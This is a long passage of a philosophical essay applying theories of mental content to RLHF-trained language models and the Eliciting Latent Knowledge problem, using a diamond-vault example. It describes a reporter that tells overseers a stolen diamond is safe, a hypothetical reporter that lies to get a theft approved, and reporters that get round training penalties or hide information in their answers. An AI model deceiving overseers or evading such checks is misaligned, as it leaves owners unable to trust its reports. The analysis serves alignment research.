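Philosophers have had a closely related argument about whether reinforcement learning from human feedback gives a language model a function that concerns the world. A language model first learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The reward model then grades the language model's answers.

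In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) distinguish a model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from its ultimate functions, the broader things it is meant to achieve by doing so. They argue that when raters judge answers for truthfulness, an answer's success depends partly on how things are in the world. The model therefore acquires the function of producing factually correct statements, and it misrepresents when it produces a false one. It doesn't have to be right very often to have this function. Similarly, a prey animal's states can be about predators even though it may frequently react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed predator.

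Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, also uses a model's training history to decide what counts as success. Suppose that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but at first hardly anybody hears about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name the capital, but right if its task is to predict how people would finish a sentence about the capital. Williams argues that next-token prediction supports the second description, because that stage of training can't penalize a likely continuation for being false. Human feedback is different because people apply standards that concern what an answer means.

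Williams's example also shows the problem with labels. Suppose the raters haven't heard the news about Kraków either. They try to reward the true answer, but they reward "Warsaw" because their scores depend on what they believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that learning depends partly on the facts, since raters' beliefs usually do. But when the raters' belief is false, they reward the answer that matches it.

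Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, presses this point against Coelho Mollo and Millière. A frog that snaps at nothing goes hungry, so the frog itself suffers when its signals are wrong. A rater, by contrast, compares the model's answer with the rater's own beliefs, and the model receives only a number. Cojocariu concludes that the model's connection to the world derives from its raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their text and feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

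Cojocariu adds that a text-trained model has no contact with what its words describe. If settlers took one to Mars, it might still suggest stepping outside for fresh air until somebody trained it on what the settlers wrote. This part of the objection is less of a problem for the vault, because the predictor gets video from the room. In ordinary cases its latent state changes when the room changes, much as a frog's visual system does when a fly appears. People supply the standard used to judge the reporter's answers during training.

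*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) makes the more sweeping objection that even fine-tuning with human feedback trains a model to predict tokens, so any beliefs the model has are about statistical relations between tokens. But by the same reasoning, the frog's signal would be about its retina, since selection also favoured the frog for responding to retinal patterns. Even if a system learned to handle something nearby, its states may still be about something farther away. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) states more precisely what needs to be shown, which is that the model has functions directed at particular things in the world and that representing those things helps it fulfil those functions.

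*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, takes the view closest to the reversed order of means and ends. It argues that before fine-tuning, a language model's internal features represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and in their annotations of the model's outputs. It also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding, even if its representations aren't directed at the world. The human simulator fits that description as long as people's beliefs are true.

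Whether the conclusion about human beliefs carries over to a reporter depends on what its training changes. Suppose the predictor already has a feature that tracks the diamond because doing so helped it forecast the video. Training on labels might only connect that feature to the word "Yes". The feature would still respond to the diamond, and human beliefs would have played no part in how it formed. But training might instead connect "Yes" to a feature that tracks what a viewer would conclude, or build such a feature if none existed. The reporter's answers would then be about human beliefs, even if every label had been correct.

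## Who uses the answers, and whether a simulator's answer is false

Neander's theory focuses on the system that produces a representation, whereas Ruth Millikan and David Papineau pay more attention to the system that uses it. Focusing on the user could change what the human simulator's "Yes" is about, because the training procedure only scores the reporter's answers, but after training somebody relies on them to protect a diamond.

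### What the frog needs

Millikan describes a representation as a message between two systems, a producer that makes it and a consumer that responds to it. In the frog, the visual system produces a signal, and the prey-catching mechanism responds by shooting out the tongue. The producer and consumer can also be separate animals, as when a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers dive for cover. Either way, selection or learning must have fitted the two to work together.

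The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this theory, a signal's content depends on its consumer's job, which is the effect for which selection kept the consumer. When consumers of that kind did the job in the past, succeeding in the way they did required the signal to correspond to some condition, and that condition gives the content. Millikan calls it a Normal condition, with a capital N because it may not be what usually happens. The prey-catching mechanism's job is to feed the frog. It did so when there was food where the frog snapped, so the signal means that frog food is there.

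The right pattern was on the retina on those occasions too, but the pattern didn't feed the frog. If a stray nerve impulse set off the signal with no pattern on the retina, and a fly happened to be in the right place, the frog would still eat. So a snap needs a fly to feed the frog, but it doesn't need the pattern. Millikan can therefore answer the distal-content problem even for a frog that never learns.

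The consumer doesn't have to succeed often. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, gives the example of vervet monkeys, which look up when they hear the eagle alarm call. Suppose that clouds and aeroplanes set off 95 of every 100 eagle calls. All the benefit of looking up comes from the other 5, so the call means "eagle" and the 95 are false.

Papineau's own version begins with desires. A desire's content is the effect it has the function of producing. Thirst is a desire for water because its function is to get water into the body. A belief's content is the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires involved. When a belief leads a hungry person to the fridge, the trip will satisfy their hunger if there is food inside, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge. The belief isn't about an image of food on the person's retina, because that image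 wouldn't satisfy their hunger.

Papineau also gives a general rule, which covers creatures without desires. Suppose a consumer's job is to achieve an end E, and it responds to a representation R with behaviour B. Then R represents the condition C that ensures that B achieves E.

It can be hard to decide how much C should include. The frog also needs oxygen, and an infected fly does it no good. Some philosophers exclude oxygen because it is present whether or not the signal occurs. Millikan excludes infection because the frog's visual system isn't sensitive to it. Papineau instead narrows the purpose assigned to the system. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, since a failure to circulate oxygen might be the fault of the lungs. Similarly, the prey-catching system has done its job once it catches the fly, even if the frog can't digest it. These disputes are about how much of the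 world beyond the retina belongs in the content, and none of them gives a reason to limit the content to the retina.

### Three users of one answer

Both philosophers' theories can be applied to a reporter, though neither philosopher discusses one. At least three things might count as the consumer of the reporter's answers.

The scoring procedure compares an answer with the label and adjusts the network. If its job is only to measure the mismatch, it works equally well on right and wrong answers. The answer then doesn't have to correspond to anything, so this consumer gives it no content. If the procedure's job is to achieve a low loss, its success depends on whether the labeller would give the same answer. "Yes" would then be about the label, or the belief behind it. But a procedure with that job is more like natural selection than the frog's tongue. Natural selection favoured frogs whose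 signals led to meals, but never itself acted on a signal. The scoring procedure therefore seems better described as shaping the producer than as a consumer.

The planner is the search procedure that picks the vault's actions. Suppose developers make it discard any plan for which the reporter outputs "No". If the planner's job is to keep the diamond on the pedestal, "Yes" has to correspond to the diamond still being there after the plan, whatever people believe. The planner has failed if the diamond is gone but everybody believes it is there, and has succeeded if the diamond is there but a smudge on the lens makes everybody think it is gone.

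This gives a way to choose between the diamond and the belief even if they have always matched. Suppose the planner has carried out 500 plans, and after each one the diamond was on the pedestal and people believed it was. The plans kept the diamond there, and people's beliefs did nothing to help.

But if developers adjusted the planner according to how people rated its videos, its function may instead be to get good ratings. Those ratings depend on whether people believe the diamond is there, regardless of whether it is. "Yes" would then be about what a person would believe. The distal-content problem has moved from the reporter to the planner, and we have to ask what counts as success for the planner.

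The easiest case is the owner, who wants the diamond kept safe and approves a plan on hearing "Yes". On Papineau's theory, the content of the resulting belief is whatever condition guarantees that approving the plan will satisfy that desire, namely that the diamond will be there. If the owner only wanted peace of mind, believing the diamond was there would be enough, but then there would be little reason to build a reporter.

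Papineau thinks content is useful because it explains success. If somebody's belief about where the lobsters are is true, that explains why their traps catch some. Suppose the diamond is on the pedestal in 5,000 of the 10,000 training scenes. The simulator outputs "Yes" for those scenes and for the 1,000 scenes of undetectable tampering, 6,000 in all. An owner who relied on every "Yes" would have the diamond 5,000 times and lose it 1,000 times. If "Yes" is about the diamond, it is true in exactly the 5,000 cases where the owner succeeds. If it is about human belief, it is true all 6,000 times, so its truth can't explain why the owner sometimes loses the diamond.

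An engineer may instead want to explain, for example, how a simulator could match the 20 mistaken labels in the earlier example. For that purpose, interpreting the answers as claims about what humans believe is more useful.

### Which user has the right history

Both theories depend on past success, and the three candidate users have very different amounts of experience with the reporter's answers. The scoring procedure has handled every answer the reporter gave in training, while the planner and the owner may never have used one before the vault opens.

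A message can have content even if it has never been sent before. A honeybee's dance may direct other bees to a place that no earlier dance indicated. Papineau explains that the dance gets its function from the whole system of dances, which has worked in the past. He also allows that codes and computer languages can get their representational purposes from designers instead of natural selection. The reporter's outputs could get their content from its designers in the same way.

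The owner also has a long history with English. In *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, Jacob describes Millikan's theory as a framework for explaining why people keep reproducing conventional linguistic signs. On this account, people keep using "the diamond is there" to report where diamonds are because it has often enough helped hearers who wanted to know. The reporter's answer uses this existing system of signs, much as a new bee dance uses the system bees already have.

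One could object that the reporter's history includes the 20 mistaken labels, for which a false "Yes" about the diamond lowered the loss. Papineau discusses a similar objection about beliefs that help because they are false. For example, an inflated view of one's own popularity might make a person more enterprising. Papineau answers that such a belief can have two functions, to boost confidence and to guide actions towards what the person wants. Its content depends on the second function, which still requires the belief to be true. Similarly, the reporter's answer could have the function of matching a mistaken label, while its content depends on its function of guiding the owner.

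This reply works only if the answer already has the function of guiding the owner. The usual examples in these theories have no break between producer and consumer. The frog's eye and tongue, for instance, evolved together, and meals helped to shape both. The reporter, however, is first trained on labels and only later connected to a user who needs the diamond. The owner could start to repair this break by looking inside the vault every month and replacing any reporter that had missed a theft, so that the owner's success would begin to shape the producer.

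If we ignore history and consider only how the parts work now, many possible consumers could fit the same process, as a comment on *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out. For the reporter, the scoring procedure, the planner and the owner would all remain candidates. Ignoring history might still be simpler, and philosophers debate whether to do so using Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by chance in a swamp. On the standard versions of these theories, which rely on history, Swampman has no thoughts about anything, and many people find that hard to accept.

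### Representing what you can't recognize

If content depends on use, a state can be about something that its producer can't detect. Pietroski objects to such contents with the example of the kimu, imaginary creatures whose love of red leads them uphill, away from predators called snorf. Climbing the hill helped the kimu survive only because there were no snorf there, so on Millikan's theory their brain state means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski argues that nothing in the kimu's behaviour suggests that they represent snorf at all.

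Millikan accepts that the state is about the absence of snorf, and replies that a state needn't represent the property that causes it. A tortoise, for example, can represent something as food even though nobody can see that it is nutritious. Carolyn Price defends the same content because it makes better sense of what the kimu do. Avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill at dawn than wanting to see something red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions two possible responses, that wanting to see red may be reason enough and that cognitive science may not need contents that make behaviour look reasonable.

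For Papineau, what the state represents depends on what else it does. If the state only makes the kimu climb away from danger, it is natural to say that it represents whether there is danger. If it also helped them find apples and avoid blood, it would have to represent something that mattered for all these activities, and "red" would be a better candidate.

The reporter's answer could also have several uses. Suppose a film studio buys a copy of the human simulator to check whether audiences will take a glass prop for a diamond. The studio succeeds if viewers would believe the prop is a diamond, so on a consumer-based theory the studio's "Yes" is about human belief, while the vault owner's "Yes" is about the diamond, even though the two networks are identical. Such a theory lets us classify an answer as false, but we can't use it to tell which kind of reporter produced the answer.

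Withrington argues in *Teleosemantics and Animal Communication* that there are real cases like the kimu. Spix's disc-winged bats roost in tube-shaped leaves and call from inside to guide the rest of their group. Roosts benefit the bats partly by protecting them from predators, so a theory based only on benefits implies that the call is partly about safety. But biologists who study the bats describe the call as conveying where the roost is. Withrington argues that a theory of content should respect such descriptions because they help explain what the animals do, and proposes adding a second requirement, that what a signal represents must also be among the things that normally cause the sender to produce it.

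A film of a diamond is enough to make the human simulator output "Yes", just as a red flag is enough to attract a kimu. But the kimu's brain state doesn't change when snorf arrive, whereas the simulator's answer usually changes when the diamond goes, because in ordinary scenes people would notice. The simulator is more like a frog that responds to flies by responding to its retina. A future theft can't cause an answer now, so Withrington's requirement would have to be about dependence instead of causation. With that change, the diamond seems to meet it. The kimu objection is therefore weaker against the claim that "Yes" is about the diamond than against the claim that the kimu represent snorf.

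### What an answer was optimized to reflect

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski (2023) proposes that a symbol means whatever it has been optimized to reflect accurately. A map and a city carry information about each other, but the map is about the city because the mapmaker changed the map to fit the city.

Several processes can optimize the same words. In *Meaning and Agency* (2023), Demski concludes that we therefore have to say whose meaning we are asking about. Scientists and the general public, for instance, try to make the word "theory" match different things. Gradient descent changed the reporter's answers to fit the labels, so on this view the simulator's "Yes" means, for gradient descent, that a labeller would say yes. English speakers correct one another's mistakes and discourage lying, so for them it means that the diamond is there.

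*Meaning and Agency* also gives a formal test for when one agent treats another's output as a belief about something. Let P₁ be an observer's probabilities and P₂ the reporter's. The observer endorses the reporter about X if

P₁(X | "P₂(X) = p") = p

An observer endorses the reporter about X if, on learning that the reporter gives X a probability of p, the observer does too. Suppose the simulator's "Yes" counts as a probability of 1 and the observer knows the counts given above. Across all 11,000 scenes, the diamond is there in 5,000 of the 6,000 where the simulator outputs "Yes", so the observer would put the probability at about 0.83 and not endorse the simulator about the diamond. If X is instead that a person would believe the diamond is there, the count is 6,000 out of 6,000, and the observer does endorse the simulator. But an owner who didn't know about the tampering would endorse the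 simulator about the diamond too. The test shows how an observer with certain beliefs should interpret the reporter, and the owner may not have the right beliefs.

In *Teleosemantics!*, Demski suggests that ELK may not need this kind of meaning, and that we may care instead about "the raw informational content". The predictor's latent state carries information about the theft regardless of what training optimized it for, and we want that information. This fits well with Christiano and colleagues' reluctance to define knowledge.

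However, raw information may be too weak a notion. In a sense, the owner already has the information about the theft in the list of actions, but can't use it. The latent state is valuable because the predictor has already computed what those actions lead to. To benefit from it, the owner still needs a reporter that turns the result into an answer, and training that reporter on human labels brings back the original problem.

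Demski also wants each claim optimized separately for accuracy. Adjusting many statements together to present a simple, coherent picture goes against an ideal of honesty, even if it makes them easier to understand. This is a reason to be cautious about consistency checks like those in the ripped-screens example, which reward a reporter for answers that fit together.

### "Yes, it is there"

In the fast-screen case, the human simulator outputs "Yes, it is there" although the diamond is gone. The table shows what each theory seems to imply.

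| Theory | What "Yes" is about | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske, if every training label was correct | The diamond or human belief | Indeterminate |
| Neander, with dependence instead of causation | Human belief | True about human belief |
| Millikan, if the scoring procedure is the consumer | Human belief, if anything | True about human belief, or no content |
| Millikan, if the planner's job is to keep the diamond | The diamond | False about the diamond |
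| Millikan, if the planner's job is to get good ratings | Human belief | True about human belief |
| Papineau, if the owner wants the diamond | The diamond | False about the diamond |
| Withrington, with dependence instead of causation and the owner as consumer | The diamond | False about the diamond |
| Demski, for gradient descent | The label | True about human belief |
| Demski, for English speakers | The diamond | False about the diamond |

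On Nicholas Shea's theory, the verdict also depends on how the reporter computes its answer.

Many of these verdicts are compatible because they concern different things. The English sentence "Yes, it is there" is about the diamond, because English speakers settled its meaning before anyone trained the reporter, and it is false.

Because the human simulator repeats the human's inference, the reporter's internal state that leads to "Yes" can be an accurate estimate of what a person would conclude. The predictor's latent state also accurately represents the diamond as being in the robber's pack. The system as a whole can therefore represent both the theft and the human's mistake correctly and still output a false sentence.

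### False, but not a lie

A false answer isn't necessarily a lie. *Teleosemantics!* describes lying as optimizing for the audience to have a different belief from one's own, and the human simulator doesn't choose its answer for its effect on the owner. Suppose a guard who has just watched the robber leave with the diamond asks whether it's still there. A liar would realize that "Yes" couldn't fool the guard, but the simulator would still output "Yes", because it computes what somebody would believe from the video and the actions, whoever is asking.

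A different reporter could output the same sentence as a lie. It might keep track of the diamond, work out that "No" would make the owner reject the plan, and choose "Yes" to get the theft approved. A liar can also say something true by accident, for example by claiming that the diamond is there while wrongly believing it is gone.

*Meaning and Agency* explains why a lie keeps its ordinary meaning. Someone who falsely claims to be very wealthy chooses the words for their effect, but on Demski's theory the words get their meaning from other speakers, who use them to describe who is wealthy. The same is true of "Yes, it is there", whether a liar or a human simulator says it.

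Whether to call the simulator dishonest depends on the definition. Friedl and colleagues contrast their evaluation simulator with an honest agent without requiring any intention to deceive. This definition seems useful, since the owner loses the diamond whether or not the simulator meant to deceive. But a search for plans to mislead people would probably find none in a human simulator, even one that gave a false answer about every hidden theft.

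Asking the reporter about itself wouldn't help either. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a person asks a language model whether it is now completely honest. The model works out what the person is most likely to believe and answers "Yes".

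## Telling the reporters apart by how they compute

The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers on every correctly labelled scene, but they compute them differently. Christiano and colleagues therefore look for a penalty on how a reporter computes its answers, so that training would select the translator even though its answers score no better.

They add this penalty, the regularizer, to the loss:

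total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

λ sets the weight of the penalty and is 0.1 in the sketch code in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge". If every label is right, the penalty alone determines which reporter has the lower loss. For each proposed penalty, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" tries to describe a predictor for which a bad reporter would still have the lower loss.

### Complexity and the Game of Life

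The simplest proposal is to penalize the reporter's complexity, meaning the amount of information needed to specify it. The simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. The translator needs only a rule for finding each human concept in the latent state, so one might expect it to be simpler.

The simulator's size depends only on the human model, while the translator's grows as the predictor's concepts get further from human ones. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the predictor represents solid bodies, a fairly short rule for counting them may be enough. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the rule for picking out a person could be very long.

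Christiano and colleagues make this more exact with their Game of Life example, in which people see only block counts. These people recognize seven kinds of object, including D, which has five cells, and E, which has 13 cells and moves in a straight line at speed 2. Their whole theory of the world fits in a small table, but the translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object.

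Suppose, with invented numbers, that the human table and the rules for reasoning with it take 10,000 bits. Five of the objects have definite patterns, each covering 100 cells. At one bit per cell, the patterns take 500 bits, so the translator is much simpler than the simulator. Now suppose each pattern covers 10,000 cells. The translator then takes 50,000 bits. The human table hardly changes, because a D still moves diagonally at speed 1 and recording the larger sizes adds fewer than 40 bits, so the simulator is now simpler.

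This assumes that the big patterns have no short description. A pattern that repeats one small tile takes few bits to describe, however large it is. Christiano and colleagues also admit that the version with atoms and fields isn't very realistic, and that nobody could extend it forever because the physical world has only finite complexity. But they find it plausible that the workings of existing networks are already complex enough to make translation complicated.

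### Computation time

Another option is to penalize the time a reporter takes to answer each question. Looking something up should be quicker than reasoning through an entire model of the world.

Size is also a problem. If the predictor's net has 10¹³ variables, even a quick operation on each one takes a lot of computation in total. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell in a pattern, so a pattern 100 times bigger takes 100 times longer to check. The simulator works with block counts. Christiano and colleagues assume that people would use bigger blocks if objects were bigger, and that getting the counts takes little computation. The second assumption seems doubtful for a reporter that has to count the cells itself, since it would have to read them all. In the vault, though, the predictor has already forecast the video, so the reporter doesn't have to compute it.

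However, the simulator's time depends on how hard the reasoning problem is, and some problems are extremely hard. The translator can reuse the results of reasoning the predictor has already done. It might therefore be faster if the training scenes contained problems that were hard to solve within the human model but already solved in the latent state.

Only the right problems would give the translator an advantage. An encrypted message that neither the predictor nor a person can read wouldn't help, because neither reporter could decode it. If the problems are easy, the simulator still needs little computation. Christiano and colleagues can't rule out a dataset that would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they find this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

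### Penalizing the end of the computation

The forecast video is the last thing the predictor computes, so a reporter that depends on it is suspicious. A reporter that tracks the diamond should be able to use variables the predictor computes earlier. Christiano and colleagues call the later variables "downstream" and propose penalizing reporters that depend on them.

The reporter can read any of the predictor's variables, but it is penalized for all the computation the predictor needed to produce the ones it reads, as well as for its own computation. If its own computation weren't penalized, it could read only the predictor's inputs, which take almost no computation to produce, and recompute everything else without penalty.

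For example, suppose the predictor works through a 30-minute scene in order, using one unit of computation per minute of the scene. In minute 12 a robber steals the diamond from behind a screen that shows a film of it, and in minute 25 the screen rips. If we ignore the reporters' own computation, the translator can output "No" after 12 units. The simulator needs 30 because it has to find out whether the video ever reveals the theft.

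This penalty comes closer than the others to a distality condition, a rule that a representation is about the object rather than the signals the object sends out. Christiano and colleagues don't draw the comparison. If the predictor follows the order of events, it computes the diamond's state before the video, so the penalty pushes the reporter towards the distal end of the causal chain. Schulte's rule for perception instead settles ties in favour of the nearest cause.

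The penalty could also favor a reporter that tracks an earlier event rather than the diamond itself. If every robber in the training scenes who brought a screen went on to steal the diamond, the reporter with the lowest penalty might output "No" as soon as a screen came through the door. This would be like learning "comes from a strawberry farm" instead of "strawberry".

Christiano and colleagues' own counterexample is a robber who deals with the camera first:

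1. In minute 5, the robber tampers with the camera so that it will show the diamond safe on its pedestal whatever happens. The robber is very competent and leaves no clue.
2. It is still open whether there will be a theft. The robber will go ahead only if nobody can detect it, and something else might yet go wrong.
3. It is already settled that people will believe the diamond is safe.
4. In minute 20, the robber takes the diamond.

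The translator can't answer until minute 20. But a reporter could save 15 units by stopping as soon as it finds a good argument that *either* the diamond will be there *or* people will believe it is. It would output "Yes" in minute 5, before the theft. When the predictor is very large, each further step takes so much computation that even a long search for such an argument can be worthwhile.

Training would favour this shortcut only if it saved computation on the training scenes without causing mistakes. Suppose that in 9,900 of the 10,000 scenes the diamond's fate and people's belief about it are both settled in minute 12. In the other 100, a fault that nobody notices freezes the camera's picture in minute 5, and guards catch a would-be thief in minute 20. The labellers correctly answer "Yes" in those scenes.

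| Reporter | Mistakes in training | Average cost in training | Answer when the robber secures the camera and then steals the diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 0 | 12.08 | "No" |
| Human simulator that waits for the whole video | 0 | 30 | "Yes" |
| Reporter with the shortcut | 0 | 11.93 | "Yes" |

The penalty easily rules out the ordinary human simulator. But the shortcut still beats the translator as long as the check it runs on each scene takes less than 0.15 units. A careful owner would leave out scenes like those 100, but scenes with a fault that nobody has noticed would remain.

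The penalty fails because it depends on the order in which the predictor can work things out, which may differ from the causal order. People form their belief at the end of the scene, but the robber determines what that belief will be before the theft. A philosopher could still call the diamond the distal object, since that depends on what causes what, but the penalty depends only on the amount of computation.

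The shortcut reporter isn't purely a human simulator, though, because when the theft is settled first, it can output "No" straight away, as the translator would. Christiano and colleagues see some hope in cases where the reporter that needs the least computation has to include a direct translator along with its shortcuts. People might then learn the two parts separately and discard the shortcuts. They put the chance of improving the penalties enough for this at under 50%, and the method would also need the shortcuts in a form that people could use.

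Entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest suggested other ways to keep a reporter from using the video. One was to penalize the reporter for the number of variables it reads. Another was to train a second network to reconstruct the video from those variables, and to penalize the reporter if that network succeeded. If the reporter can choose which variables to read in each scene, both suggestions face a version of the camera-first problem, because it may need fewer variables to predict what people will believe than to determine what is true.

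Giving the reporter a fixed set of variables for each question would prevent it from choosing which variables to read. But a predictor might store its conclusions as a list of sentences in an internal language, in whatever order it reached them, so nobody could say in advance where to find the sentence about the diamond.

### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A direct translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. It might report a diamond when the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would give nonsense with a predictor that used those variables for something else. A human simulator needs only the actions and the video, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing reporters that work with many predictors, where "work" means roughly that a person would find the answers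 plausible.

The penalty is the logarithm of the number of predictors the reporter works with, added to the reporter's own complexity. In base 2, that logarithm is the number of bits needed to pick out the actual predictor from among them. A translator already contains a lot of information about its predictor, so fewer additional bits are needed.

A bad reporter can get around this by memorizing what the predictor should look like. It makes a few spot checks, simulates a human if the predictor passes, and outputs nonsense if it doesn't. It then works with only one predictor, so its logarithm is zero. The checks take little time, but the memorized description adds to its complexity. Suppose the translator takes 3,000 bits and the simulator 1,000, not counting anything memorized:

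| Reporter | Predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe | Predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator, which also works with some other predictors | 3,000 + 7,500 = 10,500 | At least 3,000 |
| Human simulator that has memorized the predictor | 11,000 + 0 = 11,000 | 2,000 + 0 = 2,000 |

The proposal favors the translator if the predictor is complicated and the human simulator if it is simple. A predictor can be simple to describe and still have an enormous number of variables, as in the Game of Life, where every cell obeys the same few rules. A realistic predictor would also need a description of the world's initial state, including a great deal about human psychology, which isn't simple. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this added complexity is enough to make the proposal work, but they don't consider the question settled.

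### Rewarding answers that vary

The human simulator gives the same answer about any two scenes that look identical to a person, so some contest entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers are hard to predict or whose answers change when the latent state changes.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that uses the latent state as a random seed, a number that a program uses to make arbitrary choices. The reporter works out which situations a person would consider possible after watching the video, then uses the latent state to pick one. For example, suppose a cloth covers the pedestal at the end of 1,000 scenes, and a viewer would think the diamond is as likely to be there as gone. The reporter could output "Yes" if the last digit of some internal variable is even and "No" if it is odd.

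If the diamond is really there in 950 of the scenes, the translator's answers are fairly predictable, with an average uncertainty of about 0.29 bits. The random reporter's answers depend on the latent state, but not on the part that represents the diamond. Their uncertainty is 1 bit, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer, so a reward for unpredictability would favour the random reporter over the translator.

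Other entrants suggested rewarding answers that are useful to a second AI, such as one that has to guess the predictor's internal state, because random answers should be harder for it to use. But the reporter could hide information in its choice of words, or in its answers about things that people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to versions that blocked the simpler ways of hiding information, though it expected that subtler ones might sometimes be possible.

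Sam Marks proposed almost the opposite, a penalty on answers that change too abruptly. For example, over ten attempted thefts, the screen might go up in 1 second, then half a second, then a quarter, and so on, until in the tenth it is too fast for the camera. The translator's answers about the ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same, while the simulator switches from "No" to "Yes". The proposal works only if similar situations have similar latent states. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" changes the latent state slightly but the situation hugely, so the translator's answers jump.

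If Christiano and colleagues had to use these methods at short notice, they would train many reporters with different penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. Only one reporter would then have to detect each theft. The approach would fail if training had rewarded any reporter for raising false alarms.

### Whether the predictor represents the diamond

All these penalties are meant to favour a reporter that reads out what the predictor represents, so they work as intended only if the predictor represents the diamond. But the predictor's training rewards only correct forecasts of the video. A feature of the predictor that correlates with the diamond might represent the diamond or only its effect on the video.

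Christiano and colleagues' informal criteria for knowing don't clearly settle this. They require that the best forecast depend on where the diamond is, and that a feature correlated with the diamond's location help cause the low loss. But a feature correlated with the diamond or its picture is usually correlated with both, and the loss compares the forecast with the picture.

Another criterion is that, in the scene at issue, the same feature makes the forecast fit the real world much better than it would fit a world where the other answer was right. Christiano and colleagues don't test this criterion on the fast screen, where it gives a surprising result. The forecast shows a diamond, which matches the footage. But the footage would have been identical, and the forecast equally good, if the diamond had still been on the pedestal behind the screen. So the predictor doesn't seem to meet the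 criterion for the question "Is the diamond there?" It does meet it for "Is there a screen in front of the camera?", because without the screen, the theft would have left an empty pedestal on the video and the forecast would have been wrong.

The predictor may still know about the theft, because Christiano and colleagues say that the criteria aren't necessary for knowledge. But forecasting the video in this scene doesn't require it to keep track of the diamond once the screen is up. That requirement would have to come from other scenes, such as ones where a screen rips and reveals what is behind it.

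In Nicholas Shea's theory, a state gets its content from a relation that the system exploits to perform its task. Williams, who applies the theory to language models, gives two conditions for exploitation. First, the system's processing must be causally sensitive to the state. If slight differences in the colour of neurons happened to match something in the world, they still wouldn't represent it, since nothing in the brain responds to those colours. Second, the relation must help explain the system's success. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between some asteroids, but that wouldn't help explain how the frog catches flies.

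What counts as success depends on the processes that made the system's behaviour stable, such as natural selection, learning from feedback, or the behaviour's contribution to the system's survival. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) points out that this makes the theory easier to apply to AI than theories based on evolution alone.

The frog's task is to catch food, which is distal, but the predictor only has to forecast video, which is proximal. The predictor's task therefore doesn't establish that it represents the diamond rather than the video. Williams describes a similar problem for a language model whose only task is to predict text. The model might exploit a match between its internal states and real geography, or only a match with how often the names of countries and cities occur together. But even a model with that task could represent real capitals as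 an intermediate step. For example, to continue a text by someone who knows little geography, it might start from the true capital and then adjust the answer.

The predictor might start from where the diamond is and then work out what the screen does to the picture. For a state to represent something, Shea requires its correlation with that thing to explain success directly, not by way of some other correlation. If the predictor combines "the diamond is gone" with "the screen rips" to forecast an empty pedestal, its correlation with the diamond explains why this step works. If it has only learned which pictures tend to follow which, its correlation with earlier pictures explains its success, and its correlation with the diamond is a by-product. So on Shea's theory, whether the predictor represents the diamond depends on how it makes the forecast.

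Williams suggests testing such rivals by strengthening or weakening each match separately in the network and seeing which change affects performance more. In the vault, researchers could take a scene where the screen rips in minute 25 and change the feature in minute 15 from "gone" to "there". If the feature stands for the diamond, the forecast should stay the same until the rip and then show a diamond. If it stands for what the camera is currently showing, the forecast should change at once. The feature might instead stand for what the camera would show without the screen. To rule that out, researchers could check whether the robber's pack turns out to be empty when a second camera sees it opened.

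Abram Demski's contest entry uses the reporter to choose the intervention. Researchers make the smallest change to the latent state that changes the reporter's answer, rerun the later part of the predictor's computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers still make sense. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a reporter that checks one fixed part of the latent state for coded messages. The smallest change is then to insert a message there, and the reporter responds by simulating what a person would say if the message were true.

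Shea's theory also applies to the reporter. Both reporters learned to match labels, but they do it by different steps. The translator succeeds because some of its internal states correlate with the diamond, and the simulator because some of its states correlate with what a person would conclude. Those states therefore have different contents. As with Neander's theory, though, the owner would have to know how a reporter works to say which content its states have.

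According to Shea's reply to critics, Frances Egan objects that his account contains an unrecognized pragmatic element and gives content no explanatory role. One could similarly ask what it adds to say that a feature "represents the diamond" in the vault once researchers know every step of the computation. It seems to add at least a prediction about which changes to a scene should change the feature, including in scenes nobody has tested.

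### When any answers can come out true

A more basic objection to asking what a network represents is that we can make almost any set of answers true if we have enough freedom in choosing the interpretation, which assigns parts of the network to words such as "diamond".

Suppose the predictor is in a different latent state in each of the 10,000 training scenes. There are 2^10,000 ways to interpret those states by sorting them into a "diamond" group and a "no diamond" group. One of these interpretations matches every label, whatever the labels are, so if 20 labels are wrong, it matches those too.

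That interpretation is just a list and wouldn't extend to new scenes, but other interpretations would. A reporter could first work out what a person would answer and then choose a meaning for "diamond" that makes the answer true. In the fast-screen case, "there is a diamond" could stand for every latent state with either a diamond or a perfect film of one. The reporter would then be translating faithfully by its own definition, but would still output "Yes" when the diamond was gone.

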